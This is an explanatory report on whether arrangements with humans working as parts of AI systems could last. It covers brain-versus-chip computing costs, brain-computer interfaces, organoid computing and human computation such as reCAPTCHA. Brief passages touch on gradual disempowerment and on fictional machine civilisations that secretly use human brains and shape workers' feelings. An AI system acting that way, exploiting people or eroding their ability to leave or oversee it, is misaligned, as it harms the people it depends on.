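# Humans as working parts of AI systems, and whether such an arrangement could last

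## What the scenarios describe and what "stable" means

Some speculative writing about artificial intelligence (AI) describes futures in which people work as parts of AI systems. They spend some or all of the day supplying brain capacity, judgement or physical labour to a system that directs the work. No single text defines the scenario, which draws on fiction, computer science, economics and evolutionary theory.

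The idea of machines that use human brains as a substrate, the physical material on which a computation runs, comes from fiction. Computer scientists already use a related technique called human computation, in which a program gives people the steps it cannot do itself. Economists have tools for studying what such work would be worth. The term symbiosis comes from biology and here means a lasting, close association between humans and AI systems. It is called mutualism if both gain and parasitism if one gains and the other is harmed.

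The scenario overlaps with two other ideas, the merge and gradual disempowerment. The merge is the proposal that humans join with AI to keep pace with it, usually through brain-computer interfaces (devices that read signals from the brain, write signals to it, or both). Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation, without a sudden takeover.

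### Five questions that fix a version

The scenarios differ so much that a sound objection to one often doesn't apply to another. A clear description of a scenario specifies what people supply (neural activity, judgement or bodily labour), who directs the work, who owns the output, whether people can leave, and whether they keep a life outside the system.

How long the arrangement lasts depends most on what the person supplies: neural activity, judgement or bodily labour. Neural activity is the firing of brain cells, which a machine might use as computing hardware without the person understanding the task at all. Judgement means decisions a person makes using her own knowledge and taste. Bodily labour is work done with the hands, legs and eyes. Each has a different competitor, so a cheaper chip could end demand for neural activity without affecting demand for the other two.

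The fourth and fifth questions can have different answers, though they seem alike. In Dan Simmons's Hyperion novels, which began in 1989, a machine civilisation called the TechnoCore secretly uses the brains of people who step through its instant-travel portals for computation. These people keep their whole lives outside the system, but they cannot resign from it because they do not know they work for it.

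From here on, this report uses an invented example, the connected worker, who is linked to a machine system for eight paid hours a day. She supplies neural activity through a brain-computer interface, and judgement when a step requires it. The system chooses her tasks and sets their pace. The company that operates the system owns the output, and she earns a wage but no share of it. She can unplug at the end of each shift, has the rest of the day to herself, and can quit the job.

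The closest published scenario to hers is in a short blog essay, *How much for your brain?* (2023), which imagines companies renting brains through an interface for a fixed period and paying at the end of each working day. Faster and well-travelled brains earn more, so a trip abroad becomes an investment. The tone is playful, and the blogger discloses at the end that ChatGPT wrote the text from the blogger's idea. The essay shows that the idea is in circulation, but it is weak evidence for much else.

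Her case falls between two others. In one, software gives a worker spoken instructions through an earpiece, one movement at a time. In the other, machines house a person's brain permanently, with or without the rest of the body.

| | Connected worker | Worker with an earpiece | Permanently housed brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person supplies | Neural activity, some judgement | Bodily labour | Neural activity |
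| Who directs the work | The machine system | The machine system | The machine system |
| Who owns the output | The operating company | The employer | The machines or their owner |
| Can the person leave? | Yes, daily and for good | Yes, if she can do without the wage | No |
| Life outside | Sixteen hours a day | The hours off shift | None, or a simulated one |

The earpiece needs no new technology, since warehouses already direct pickers by headset. It reverses the connected worker's role, because the software does the thinking and the person does the lifting. The housed brain serves as computing hardware, as the connected worker's does, but it has no wage, no rival employer and no way to resign. The connected worker falls between these two cases, and has to be worth something to the company both as hardware and as an employee. If her brain costs more to compute with than a chip, the company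 may still want her judgement, but if it wants neither her computing nor her judgement, her freedom to resign is worth very little.

### A stable endpoint, and three ways out

A stable endpoint is a state that recovers from small departures and that no actor able to change it would gain by leaving. Traffic on a road without rules shows why the definition needs both conditions. Suppose a share x of drivers keeps right and the rest keep left. A driver on the right risks a head-on collision with the share 1 − x who keep left, while a driver on the left risks one with the share x who keep right, so keeping right is safer whenever x is above one half.

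When everybody keeps right, a driver who drifts over the line has every reason to move back, so the state is stable. If drivers are evenly split between the two sides, neither side is safer and nobody gains by crossing, so the split meets the second part of the definition. It fails the first part because one extra driver on the right makes that side a little safer, which leads others to move over until all the traffic is on one side.

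Stability also depends on who is "able to change" the arrangement. In 1966, driving on the left in Sweden was stable against individual drivers, because none of them could gain by switching alone. But the government could switch everyone at once, and in September 1967 it did. Any claim that an arrangement is stable therefore needs a list of the actors. For the connected worker, the list includes herself, her fellow workers, the company, its competitors and the government. It also includes the machine system, if it has aims of its own and the means to act on them.

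In her case, a small departure could be the company running one night shift on machines alone, a worker staying linked for a ninth hour, or a tenth of the workforce quitting. The arrangement corrects the first if the night shift turns out worse or more expensive and the company brings people back, the second if the extra hour isn't worth it to one side or the other, and the third if a better wage fills the empty places. If one of these departures grows instead, the arrangement is ending in one of three ways.

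Obsolescence is the outcome in which the system drops its human parts because it does as well without them. Where only the night shift ran without people, every shift now does. The people who are dropped do not necessarily fare badly. Screen Rant, an entertainment site, describes a fan theory about *The Matrix*, the 1999 film in which machines keep humanity in a simulated world. On this theory, humans are obsolete, but the machines maintain the simulation as a wildlife preserve to save them from extinction.

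Absorption is the outcome in which people remain inside the system but no longer act as separate agents. Their working hours may grow from nine to ten and then to twenty, or the hours may stay the same while the system comes to shape what they want. This exit is the hardest to detect from outside, because headcount and output may not change. A careless reader could also mistake it for perfect stability, since no human is left who could gain by leaving. It isn't stable, because an arrangement between humans and machines needs two parties and only one remains.

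In withdrawal, the humans end the arrangement by ceasing to supply the system, or by breaking it, while it still has a use for them. Simmons gives a drastic case in *The Fall of Hyperion* (1990), where the human government destroys the portals to cut the TechnoCore off from the human brains it uses. Whole worlds depended on the portals for food and trade, and their people suffer badly. People can keep a formal right to leave long after the consequences of leaving have become unbearable, so the connected worker's sixteen free hours count for more if she could also live without the eight she spends connected.

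Stability in this sense is no compliment. A parasitic arrangement can be stable, and one that benefits everybody can fall apart within a decade.

### Butler's aphids and Licklider's interim

The idea is older than the computer. The English writer Samuel Butler first set it out in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter dated 13 June 1863 to the *Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. The letter treats the lever, the wedge and the pulley as the earliest forms of mechanical life. According to his preface to *Erewhon*, Butler rewrote and enlarged the piece in 1865 for another paper, the *Reasoner*. The best-known version is "The Book of the Machines", a treatise in his novel *Erewhon* (1872). The narrator claims to translate it from the work of an unnamed author in an imaginary country.

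That author fears the speed at which machines change, not any existing machine, and he compares the present ones to the early saurians that came before man. In his best example, one railway engine whistles and another backs away, but only because the second engine's driver hears the whistle. He then imagines a day when the driver's ears will be "no longer needed" because the machine does its own hearing. In this case of obsolescence, the driver is a component with one function, hearing, and he lasts until somebody builds a substitute.

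Butler's fictional author later raises a different possibility, that man could become a parasite upon the machines, "an affectionate machine-tickling aphid". He argues that the human body is already such a swarm of parasites that it may belong more to them than to the man. Real ants stroke aphids to obtain a sugary fluid, but Butler's aphid does the stroking. His humans live off the machines and tend them in return, so the burden of support falls on the machines. The swarm is also relevant to absorption, since a man who is himself a colony has no very firm boundary.

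The invented writer in Butler's *Erewhon* proposes destroying the more advanced machines at once, harmless as they are, while people can still withdraw. Because the book is satire and the argument is a character's, it should not be read as a forecast. It is useful because it separates the outcomes so early and clearly.

The psychologist and computing pioneer J. C. R. Licklider brought the biological term "symbiosis" into computer science in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960). His model was the fig tree and the wasp that pollinates it. The wasp's larva feeds inside the fig's ovary, and the two species depend on each other for pollination and food. Licklider wanted a similar coupling between people and computers. Computers were fast and exact but did only one or a few simple operations at a time, while people were slow and noisy but flexible, with many channels active in parallel. People would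 set the goals, frame the hypotheses, judge the results and handle the very improbable cases that no programmer had foreseen, and the computer would do the routine work in between.

By Licklider's standard, the connected worker is not a symbiont. He distinguished symbiosis from two other kinds of system. In the older kind, tools extended a human operator who supplied all the direction. In the newer kind, which he suggested calling "humanly extended machines", the people who remained were "there more to help than to be helped" and mainly handled functions that engineers had found infeasible to automate. He regarded these machines as automatic systems that had fallen short of their goal. The connected worker belongs to the newer kind because she takes her tasks from the system. She is still part of a symbiosis in the looser sense that includes parasitism, but her position is weak if she fills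 a gap in the automation, because the engineers then have a reason to close it.

Licklider also kept a log of his own working hours in 1957. About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think: finding information, plotting graphs and converting other people's figures. Comparing six experiments took him hours of calculation and then a few seconds of looking. He was the only subject and admitted that the sample was inadequate. Still, if machines take over the clerical work, the judgement left for a person may come in short bursts, and a company that wanted only judgement might have little use for one person's brain for an unbroken eight-hour shift.

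Licklider did not expect the partnership to last forever. To avoid arguing with AI enthusiasts, he conceded that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future, but he expected a "fairly long interim" of joint work first. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much thinking of military significance on their own until 1980. Licklider calculated that this left five years to develop symbiosis and fifteen to use it, and added that the fifteen might be ten or five hundred. Even if it lasted five hundred years, the partnership he described would be a transition rather than an endpoint, because the progress in machines that he expected to make it obsolete would already be under way.

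### Brains as processors in fiction

Neil Gaiman's short story "Goliath" gives the fullest picture of the permanently housed brain. According to a blog post on *Neil Gaiman's "Goliath"*, he wrote it for the official website of *The Matrix* after reading the film's script. *Matrix Comics*, on the fan site Matrix Resolutions, retells the plot. An alien missile kills two hundred thousand people whom the machines had wired in parallel as a central processing unit. A "mirror" takes over their work, and the simulated world resumes from a copy twenty minutes old. The machines then run the simulation faster to compute a response, and the narrator lives through ten years in 37 minutes. He comes to believe that people dream with the small part of the brain that the machines leave free.

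At the end the machines send him into space to destroy the alien ship, with no plan for his return, because they regard him as a disposable part. He dies grateful to them. Matrix Resolutions suggests that his gratitude may be part of his design. That possibility matters for any test of stability, because a system that can design its workers' feelings can remove their wish to leave, and their contentment is then not evidence of whether they benefit.

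According to a popular story, the first script of *The Matrix* also had the machines using people as processors, and the film-makers changed this to batteries because audiences would not follow it. The evidence is weak. David Wheeler (2017), in *Why are Humans used as Batteries (a power source) in the Matrix?*, describes the story as "persistent rumors". Screen Rant cites a DVD commentary in which the Wachowskis, who wrote and directed the film, say they "originally had a different idea", but adds that they never confirmed Gaiman's version. Gaiman worked from a script, so his story may preserve an early draft, but it may equally be the source of the rumour.

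Human batteries are a poor premise. Wheeler quotes a figure of 6,000 to 10,000 British thermal units for the heat a human body gives off each day, or roughly 75 to 120 watts, and the machines would have to supply more energy than that as food. His explanation, a fan's repair of the plot hole, doesn't depend on efficiency. Machine law in the films requires the deletion of any program without a purpose. Wheeler argues that if the law also covers humans, generating power gives each of them a purpose, so the machines can legally spare them. Imprisoning humans but keeping them alive satisfies both the factions that fear them and the factions that like them, which avoids a civil war. This arrangement has the form that a stable endpoint requires, because the human part survives despite being wasteful, since no faction with the power to remove it would gain from the fight that followed.

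## What a human brain offers as computing hardware

Humans are a poor source of power but might be more useful as processors. A human brain runs on about 20 watts and does things that no computer could do until recently. Whether a company would rent one as hardware depends on what the same computation costs on a chip, and on how much of the brain's computation anyone can access from outside.

### From neurons to rented chips

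The best-known estimate of the brain's computing power comes from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). He measures it in floating point operations (additions, subtractions, multiplications or divisions) per second, or FLOP/s. After consulting more than 30 experts, he thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough for any task a brain can do, given the right software, and gave a chance of under 10 per cent that it takes more than 10²¹ FLOP/s.

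Carlsmith relies mostly on a count of the brain's signals, which he explains in a shorter companion piece, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020). The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, joined by 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ connections called synapses. He thinks a typical neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals reach synapses every second. A simple model of one signal's effect on the receiving neuron takes about one operation, and he allows up to a hundred in case that model omits something important. The total is therefore 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He guesses that this range also covers learning and the brain's slower chemical signals.

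Carlsmith's other methods serve as checks. One starts with the computing power that software needs for a task people also do, and scales up to the whole brain. An image-recognition network called EfficientNet-B2 needs about 10⁹ operations per picture, and people recognise around ten pictures a second, so matching them takes 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. Carlsmith multiplies this by 100 because the network is worse than a person, and assumes the task uses between 0.01 and 0.1 per cent of the brain. This gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, though he calls these inputs "very made-up". The same method applied to recent models of the retina gives as much as 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

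Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, so an ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could perform at most about 7 × 10²¹ ordinary operations a second. Carlsmith doubts that matching a brain takes more than that, but he does not treat the limit as certain. He also mentions, without vetting them, two estimates based on how fast the brain moves information. One is 10¹⁴ operations a second or less, and the other is 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷.

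Companies rent accelerators, which are chips built for AI computation, by the hour. Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers at its peak and draws up to 700 watts. Carlsmith's middle estimate for the brain is therefore about equal to one H100 at peak speed. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a median rent of $1.60 an hour in November 2026 for the group of chips that includes the H100. Amazon charges $5.97 an hour per H100 for capacity reserved in advance, according to the October 2026 update of IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025).

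| | Low estimate | Middle estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP/s to match a brain | 10¹³ | 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁷ |
| H100 chips | One hundredth | 1 | 100 |
| Power draw | 7 watts | 700 watts | 70 kilowatts |
| Hourly rent at $1.60 a chip | 1.6 cents | $1.60 | $160 |
| Hourly rent at $5.97 a chip | 6 cents | $5.97 | $597 |

Real programs seldom reach half of a chip's peak speed, so a cautious buyer would budget at least twice these rents. Switching to a newer chip makes little difference to them. Nvidia's B200 does a bit more than twice the work of an H100, and the cheapest listing in gpu-cost.pages.dev's *NVIDIA B200 rental price per hour* was about $3.50 an hour in June 2026.

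Memory could matter more than speed. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that specifying every synapse would take about 50 terabytes of storage. That would fill the memory of more than 600 H100s, which would cost at least $1,000 an hour to rent. But Zheng and Meister consider 50 terabytes a vast overestimate of what a brain holds. They estimate that everything a person inherits in her genes and learns in a hundred years comes to about 5 gigabytes, which would fit in the 80 gigabytes of memory on a single H100.

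### Twenty watts and the body that comes with them

A brain uses about 20 watts but needs a living body, and together they give off roughly 100 watts day and night. A worker who links up for eight hours a day therefore uses about 300 watt-hours for each hour of linked time. Counting the whole body reduces the brain's energy advantage over one H100 from a factor of 35 to a little over two.

Energy is a small part of the cost. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, an H100 uses seven cents of electricity an hour, and even the hundred chips in the high estimate use $7 worth. Keeping a person alive in a rich country costs more. The US government's 2025 poverty guideline for a single person was $15,650 a year, or $7.83 for each hour of a 2,000-hour working year. At the World Bank's extreme poverty line of $3 a day, keeping a person alive costs about 38 cents for each hour of an eight-hour shift.

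In every country, a brain costs far more than the equivalent chips if the low estimate is right. If the high one is right, a brain is much cheaper everywhere, since $7.83 of upkeep replaces at least $160 of rented chips. On the middle estimate, a person living at the World Bank's line costs less than an H100, while an American at the poverty guideline costs more at either of the two rental prices. The American breaks even if matching a brain takes between 1.3 and 4.9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, depending on the rent, which is well inside Carlsmith's range. The break-even point might be lower with an expensive supplier, since IntuitionLabs found on-demand rates of up to $14.24 per chip at the large cloud companies in September 2026. Upkeep is only the minimum cost of a worker, and how the price of computing would affect her wage is a separate matter.

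So the price of chips alone does not rule out the connected worker. But Carlsmith's estimate of how large a computer must be to do a brain's work doesn't show how much of a computer's work a brain could do. A brain could do very little of it, since a person multiplying long numbers on paper manages well under one operation a second. Carlsmith himself warns against drawing conclusions about particular machines from his figures. In his summary, he compares his task to studying a steel bridge to learn how many bricks a new bridge would need.

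The company therefore gets the value in the table only if it wants everything that brains already do. If it used only her visual cortex, it would be renting between 1 and 10 per cent of her neurons. At the middle estimate and the lower rent, that share is worth 1.6 to 16 cents an hour.

### Ten bits a second

The company must also get the results out. Zheng and Meister measure how fast people can do this by asking how many different actions a person could have taken in a given time. The unit is the bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. An advanced typist produces 120 words a minute, or two a second. At five characters a word, she makes ten keystrokes a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives:

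2 words a second × 5 characters a word × 1 bit a character = 10 bits a second

Finger speed does not explain the result, because typists slow down sharply when they copy random characters, which carry more information each. Zheng and Meister also looked at people who inspect a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, and one record-holder memorised the one in front of him in roughly 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits a second. Memorising a shuffled pack of cards reaches about 18 bits a second. Ten bits a second is a round number, and the rates in their survey vary by a factor of ten, from about 5 for choosing between signals in a laboratory to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects, with speech at 39.

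At 10 bits a second, the connected worker produces 288,000 bits, or 36 kilobytes, in an eight-hour shift (28,800 seconds). That is the information in the 57,600 words a typist would type in the same time at full speed without a pause. Even at 50 bits a second, she would produce only 180 kilobytes. The New York Times (2024), reporting on the study, put a typical American home's download rate at about 262 million bits a second. At that rate, the 36 kilobytes would download in about a millisecond.

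In the same newspaper report, the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei objected that counting the unconscious control of posture and walking would give a far higher rate. Angle makes the same point with a calculation in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*. Describing fourteen groups of joints, each with ten possible positions and updated ten times a second, takes about 465 bits a second. This control of the body matters to an employer who needs someone to climb a ladder, but it is of little use to a company that wants computing.

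A better objection is that the limit applies to what people do, and a company could read neurons directly. Zheng and Meister calculate that a single neuron in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, transmits about 10 bits a second, as much as the whole person, so thousands of electrodes could record far more. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds* (Jiang, 2026) explains why this need not speed up communication. A person has many half-formed words and cancelled movements in her brain at any moment. Establishing which of them she means depends on her choosing, and more electrodes don't make her choose faster.

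A company that rents neurons might skip that step, since it doesn't need to know what she means. But it would then be recording her brain's own activity, such as keeping her balance, registering an itch on her arm, or forming a sentence she decided not to say. The company has to put its question into those neurons before it can get an answer from them.

### What implants can read and write

The fastest readout from a human brain so far is about as fast as using a hand. In October 2026 Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company, announced a cursor-control record of 11.32 bits a second and claimed that most able-bodied people are slower. The Indian news outlet ETV Bharat (2026) notes that nobody has independently verified the comparison.

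Implants that decode attempted speech are close behind. Neuralink reported that a patient with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerves controlling movement, reached 75 words a minute in the first week after surgery. The decoder got 5.8 per cent of words wrong with a vocabulary of 125,000. Calculated the same way as for the typist, that speed is a little over 6 bits a second. 江流川 (2026), in *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名*, points out that Neuralink has published no full paper and has not said whether 75 was the average or the peak. A team at the University of California, San Francisco, had already reached 78 words a minute in 2023, and a Stanford team reached 62 that year, with 23.8 per cent of words wrong.

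Endurance has improved more than speed. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) describes a man who works full time with his implant and needs no researchers present. 江流川 reports that he used it at home for more than 3,800 hours over 19 months, an average of between six and seven hours a day. An eight-hour shift on an implant is therefore no longer far-fetched, at least when the person directs the machine, as this man does.

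El Español's *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma* (2026) quotes Musk's promise that output from the brain will far exceed the fastest speech or typing within a few years. Zheng and Meister predict that his brain will communicate with the computer at about 10 bits a second, and they suggest he use a telephone instead. The record of 11.32 bits a second fits their prediction, but decoders are still improving, so it cannot settle the argument. Jiang leaves open the possibility that people plan faster internally than their behaviour reveals.

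Writing into the brain is much cruder. In a trial published in October 2025, a retinal implant called PRIMA gave 26 of 32 patients a meaningful improvement in sight after a year. Zheng and Meister's earlier verdict, that every patient with a retinal implant remained legally blind after decades of effort, is now too harsh. But PRIMA has only 378 pixels, and it sends images to a part of the nervous system that evolved to receive them. The cortex has no comparable input for a scheduling problem or a protein structure. Even skills that people already have are hard to transfer. Jiang argues that a pianist's brain activity would be useless to another person unless it also matched that person's hands, hearing and way of correcting mistakes.

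### Experiments with brains as components

Researchers have used people as parts of information-processing systems by showing them something and measuring their reaction. The most practical attempt was the Cognitive Technology Threat Warning System, which the US military research agency DARPA built to help soldiers spot distant people and vehicles. A 120-megapixel camera scanned the terrain, and software picked out possible targets. A soldier looked at these pictures, about ten a second, while wearing an electroencephalography (EEG) cap, which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. The brain produces a recognisable wave about 300 milliseconds after a person sees something they are watching for, and the system kept the pictures that triggered this wave.

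DARPA reported in September 2012 that the camera and software alone raised 810 false alarms an hour. Adding a soldier in an EEG cap cut this to five, and the combined system recognised 91 per cent of targets. This is the best evidence that connecting a brain to a computer can be worthwhile. The soldier supplied a visual judgement that the software could not make, faster than she could have pressed a button.

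The advantage did not last long. That same autumn, a neural network called AlexNet won the leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and the field changed quickly. If classifying a picture takes 10⁹ operations, an H100 running at its peak could in principle classify a million pictures a second. If a network as good as a person needed a hundred times as much computation, which is Carlsmith's middle guess, the chip could still classify ten thousand pictures a second, compared with the soldier's ten.

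Keith Davis and colleagues at the University of Helsinki combined brain responses from several people in *Brainsourcing* (2020). Thirty volunteers in EEG caps looked at pictures of faces and mentally noted whether each had a given feature, such as blond hair or a smile, without pressing any buttons. A classifier then predicted the labels from their brain responses. On a score where chance gives 0.50 and perfection 1, single volunteers averaged 0.67, and a crowd of twelve reached 0.94. Combining people clearly cancels noise in the recordings, but it is an inefficient way to label faces, since any one of the twelve could have said who was smiling.

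In BrainNet (2019), a team at the University of Washington and Carnegie Mellon University sent information into a brain as well as reading it out. Three people in separate rooms played a simplified version of the falling-block game Tetris. Two "senders" could see the whole screen, and each chose whether to rotate the block by looking at one of two lights that flickered at different rates. An EEG cap detected the choice. A magnetic coil then stimulated the visual part of the third person's brain, so that this "receiver" saw a flash of light for "rotate" and none for "don't". The receiver, who couldn't see where the block had to fit, weighed the two messages and made the decision, also through an EEG cap. The senders then saw the result and had one chance to correct it.

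In BrainNet, five groups of three people played 16 rounds each and got 81 per cent of them right. If both kinds of mistake were equally likely, that is about 0.3 bits of information per round from three brains. In some rounds the experimenters scrambled one sender's messages, and the receivers learned to trust the other sender more. The interesting part, deciding whom to trust, took ordinary human judgement, while the brain stimulation carried one yes or no at a time.

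### Neurons without the person

If living neurons turn out to be good hardware, a company may prefer to use lab-grown cells instead of employees. In a 2022 paper in *Neuron*, Brett Kagan and colleagues at Cortical Labs, an Australian company, described growing about 800,000 human or mouse neurons on a grid of electrodes and connecting them to the video game Pong. The ball's position determined which electrodes stimulated the culture, and activity in other regions moved the paddle. The cells received a predictable signal when the paddle hit the ball and a random one when it missed. Rallies grew longer within five minutes of play, which the team interpreted as learning. The cells still played poorly, and other neuroscientists objected to the team calling this behavior "sentience."

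In 2025 Cortical Labs began selling a self-contained version, the CL1, for about $35,000. It keeps human neurons alive for up to six months, and customers can also access the cells over the internet. In early 2026 the company showed neurons on a CL1 playing the shooting game *Doom*. They played better than random firing would, but at a beginner's level. Conventional software translated the game into stimulation for the cells and their activity into moves, so it is hard to tell how much of the playing the neurons did.

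The Swiss company FinalSpark rents out access to organoids, small balls of neurons grown from human stem cells. Its 2024 description of the service lists 16 organoids, each with about 10,000 neurons and a working life of around 100 days. FinalSpark claims that living neurons are up to a million times more energy-efficient than digital processors. The cells use very little energy, but the equipment that feeds and warms them uses much more. A rack of 30 Cortical Labs CL1 units draws between 850 and 1,000 watts, or about 30 watts per unit. Each unit therefore uses more power than a whole human brain, with less than a hundred-thousandth as many neurons.

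Neither company has shown that a culture can do a useful computation more cheaply than an ordinary chip, or that customers can program one as they would a computer. A connected worker's brain is far larger than a culture and already trained, but the worker must be paid and can quit. If engineers learned to program living tissue, they would probably do so first in a dish, where they can reach the cells without surgery.

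### Running somebody else's program

People learn from very little data. This is a stronger argument for brains than their energy efficiency, which is less persuasive than it sounds. Zheng and Meister calculate that someone who memorised at a memory champion's pace, day and night for a hundred years, would take in less than 4 gigabytes. Meta trained its Llama 3 language models on about 15 trillion word fragments, or roughly 60 terabytes of text. The comparison overstates the brain's advantage, since the eyes alone deliver gigabits a second and some of that may shape the brain in ways that memory contests don't measure. But a person can often learn a new task from a handful of examples, and a company with an unusual problem and no data would pay for that.

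A company would pay for a worker's skill only once if it could record her answers and train a model on them. A trained model can run on as many chips as the company rents, while every new worker has to learn the skill again. Human learning stays valuable where the problem changes faster than anyone can retrain the model.

In the scenario's purest form, though, the company uses her neurons to run whatever programs it chooses, as the machines do in Gaiman's "Goliath". Engineers would have to know what each group of neurons does with its inputs, deliver the right inputs to the right cells, and read the results before the brain's other activity obscured them. Neuralink's implant has about a thousand electrodes, or one for every hundred million neurons. The signals also drift, so even after Neuralink's latest improvements, some users recalibrate for ten minutes a week just to move a cursor.

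Not knowing how neurons compute is a bigger obstacle than the wiring. Carlsmith notes that researchers cannot yet reliably measure how a neuron turns inputs into outputs while an animal is behaving. Anyone who could do that across a whole brain, well enough to reprogram it, would know most of what is needed to build the same thing in silicon. Making a brain programmable may therefore be as hard as building an artificial one, and anyone who succeeded would have no reason to use the brain, since a silicon version would run all day and could be copied.

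Engineers can use neurons for some computing without understanding how they do it, through a technique called reservoir computing. They feed signals into a complicated physical system, leave the system as it is, and train only a simple program to interpret the output. Researchers at Indiana University did this with a brain organoid in 2023. They converted recordings of eight people pronouncing vowels into electrical pulses and sent these to the organoid. After two days of training, the system's accuracy at identifying the speaker rose from about 51 to 78 per cent. But every signal still has to pass through the electrodes, a modest chip can also recognise eight voices, and a healthy person's brain wouldn't stay as passive as an organoid while others used it.

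A company can also run a new program on a person by explaining the task to her, which is a much older method. This uses everything she knows, including tacit knowledge that she couldn't write down, such as how a good weld looks or when a customer is about to lose his temper. Such knowledge is the best reason to want her brain in particular. According to Jiang, this kind of practical skill depends on the brain, the body and the surroundings working together, so it would probably be hard to extract through electrodes in the cortex. The company has to show her the weld and ask about it. It can do that with a screen and a microphone, so the most clearly valuable part of her work doesn't require an implant.

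## How long people stay useful inside machine systems

Companies already pay for human judgement without using implants. How long they will continue depends on a worker's marginal contribution, which is what she and the machine achieve together minus what the machine achieves alone. The company gains by keeping her as long as that contribution is worth more than her wages plus any losses from delay. A machine that finishes in a second may have to wait a minute for her answer.

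The test doesn't measure how good a worker is on her own. A mediocre worker who notices what the machine misses can be more useful than an expert who makes the same mistakes as the machine.

### When checking the machine makes it worse

Suppose the connected worker checks 1,000 of the machine's decisions in a shift. She corrects 60 per cent of its mistakes, but she also overrules 5 per cent of its right answers. If the machine alone is right in a share p of cases, she changes the share of right answers by:

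0.6 × (1 − p) − 0.05 × p

If each extra right answer earns the company $5, she has to add 50 of them a shift to cover her $200 wage and the $50 cost of the delay.

| Machine's accuracy alone | Mistakes she corrects | Right answers she spoils | Net change | Value | After $250 of costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 120 | 40 | +80 | $400 | +$150 |
| 90% | 60 | 45 | +15 | $75 | −$175 |
| 96% | 24 | 48 | −24 | −$120 | −$370 |

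Her skill is the same in every row. Once the machine's accuracy passes about 85 per cent, her work is worth less to the company than her wage. Above about 92 per cent, she makes the whole system less accurate, so the company would do better without her even if she worked for free.

She could overrule the machine less often, but at 96 per cent accuracy it makes only 40 mistakes in 1,000 decisions, so even a flawless checker would add $200 and cost $250. If each mistake cost $5,000, a careful checker who caught a handful would be well worth her wage. The company could also send her only the decisions where the machine's confidence is low. That would reduce the delay and give her fewer chances to overrule a correct answer, but the company would then need fewer workers.

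### Words that computers could not read

The computer scientist Luis von Ahn built the best-known human computation systems. In his talk abstract *Human Computation* (2010), he described treating "human brains as processors in a distributed system", each doing a small part of a large computation. He added that people, unlike processors, need an incentive to take part, which games could provide. An earlier abstract with the same title compares the 7 million hours of labour that went into the Empire State Building with the billions of hours people spend on computer solitaire every year.

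His ESP Game went online in August 2003. It paired strangers at random and showed both of them the same picture. They couldn't communicate, and they scored by typing the same word. The picture was all they had in common, so the easiest way to agree was to describe it. Once both had typed "purse", the game stored it as a label and moved on to the next picture. Words that earlier pairs had agreed on became taboo for that picture, which pushed later players towards more specific ones.

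Von Ahn and Dabbish report in *Labeling Images with a Computer Game* (2004) that 13,630 players produced 1,271,451 image labels in four months. Fifteen people who had not played reviewed the labels for 20 images and said they would have used about 85 per cent of them to describe the image to someone who couldn't see it. The players were unpaid, and 33 of them played for more than 50 hours each. When a player had no partner, the game could substitute a recording of someone's earlier guesses, so it could already run with one live player instead of two.

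Von Ahn's next system, reCAPTCHA, had website visitors transcribe words from scanned books and newspapers as part of a test they already had to take. The test, called a CAPTCHA, keeps automated programs off a website, in those days usually by asking visitors to read distorted letters. Libraries and companies were scanning old books and newspapers, but text-recognition software could not read the faded print. *reCAPTCHA* (2008), by von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues, explains how the system combined the two tasks. Two recognition programs read each page, and the system sent visitors any word that the programs disagreed on or that was missing from the dictionary.

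A visitor saw two words and had to type both. The system had the answer to only one of them, the control word. If she typed it correctly, the system accepted her as human and counted her reading of the unknown word as one vote. Each program's guess counted as half a vote, and a reading needed 2.5 votes to win. Two people who gave the same reading could therefore settle a word if it matched one program's guess, and three could settle it even if it matched neither.

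In a sample of 24,080 words from the *New York Times* archive, standard software alone got 83.5 per cent right, while reCAPTCHA, which added human readers, got 99.1 per cent. The human readers added about 3,760 correct words and brought the accuracy up to the level that professional transcribers guarantee.

In its first year, visitors solved 1.2 billion of these puzzles and deciphered 440 million words. Each puzzle took about 13 seconds, so each word took about 36 seconds of human time, while a typist can type one a second. But the visitors had to pass some test anyway, and nobody paid them, so almost any contribution was worth having. A paid employee has to contribute much more to be worth the wage.

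### From answers to training data

Von Ahn wanted computers to take over the work people did in his systems. He and Dabbish called a program that could label pictures by itself "a more important goal" than their image-labeling game, and offered the game's labels as training data for one. Smithsonian magazine found that researchers cared less about getting people to do dull chores than about teaching computers to do them. Even an attack on reCAPTCHA could help. Its words were ones that recognition software had failed to read, so a program that broke the test would be better recognition software. When Google bought reCAPTCHA, von Ahn and Cathcart wrote in *Teaching computers to read* (2009) that "crowds teach computers" through it.

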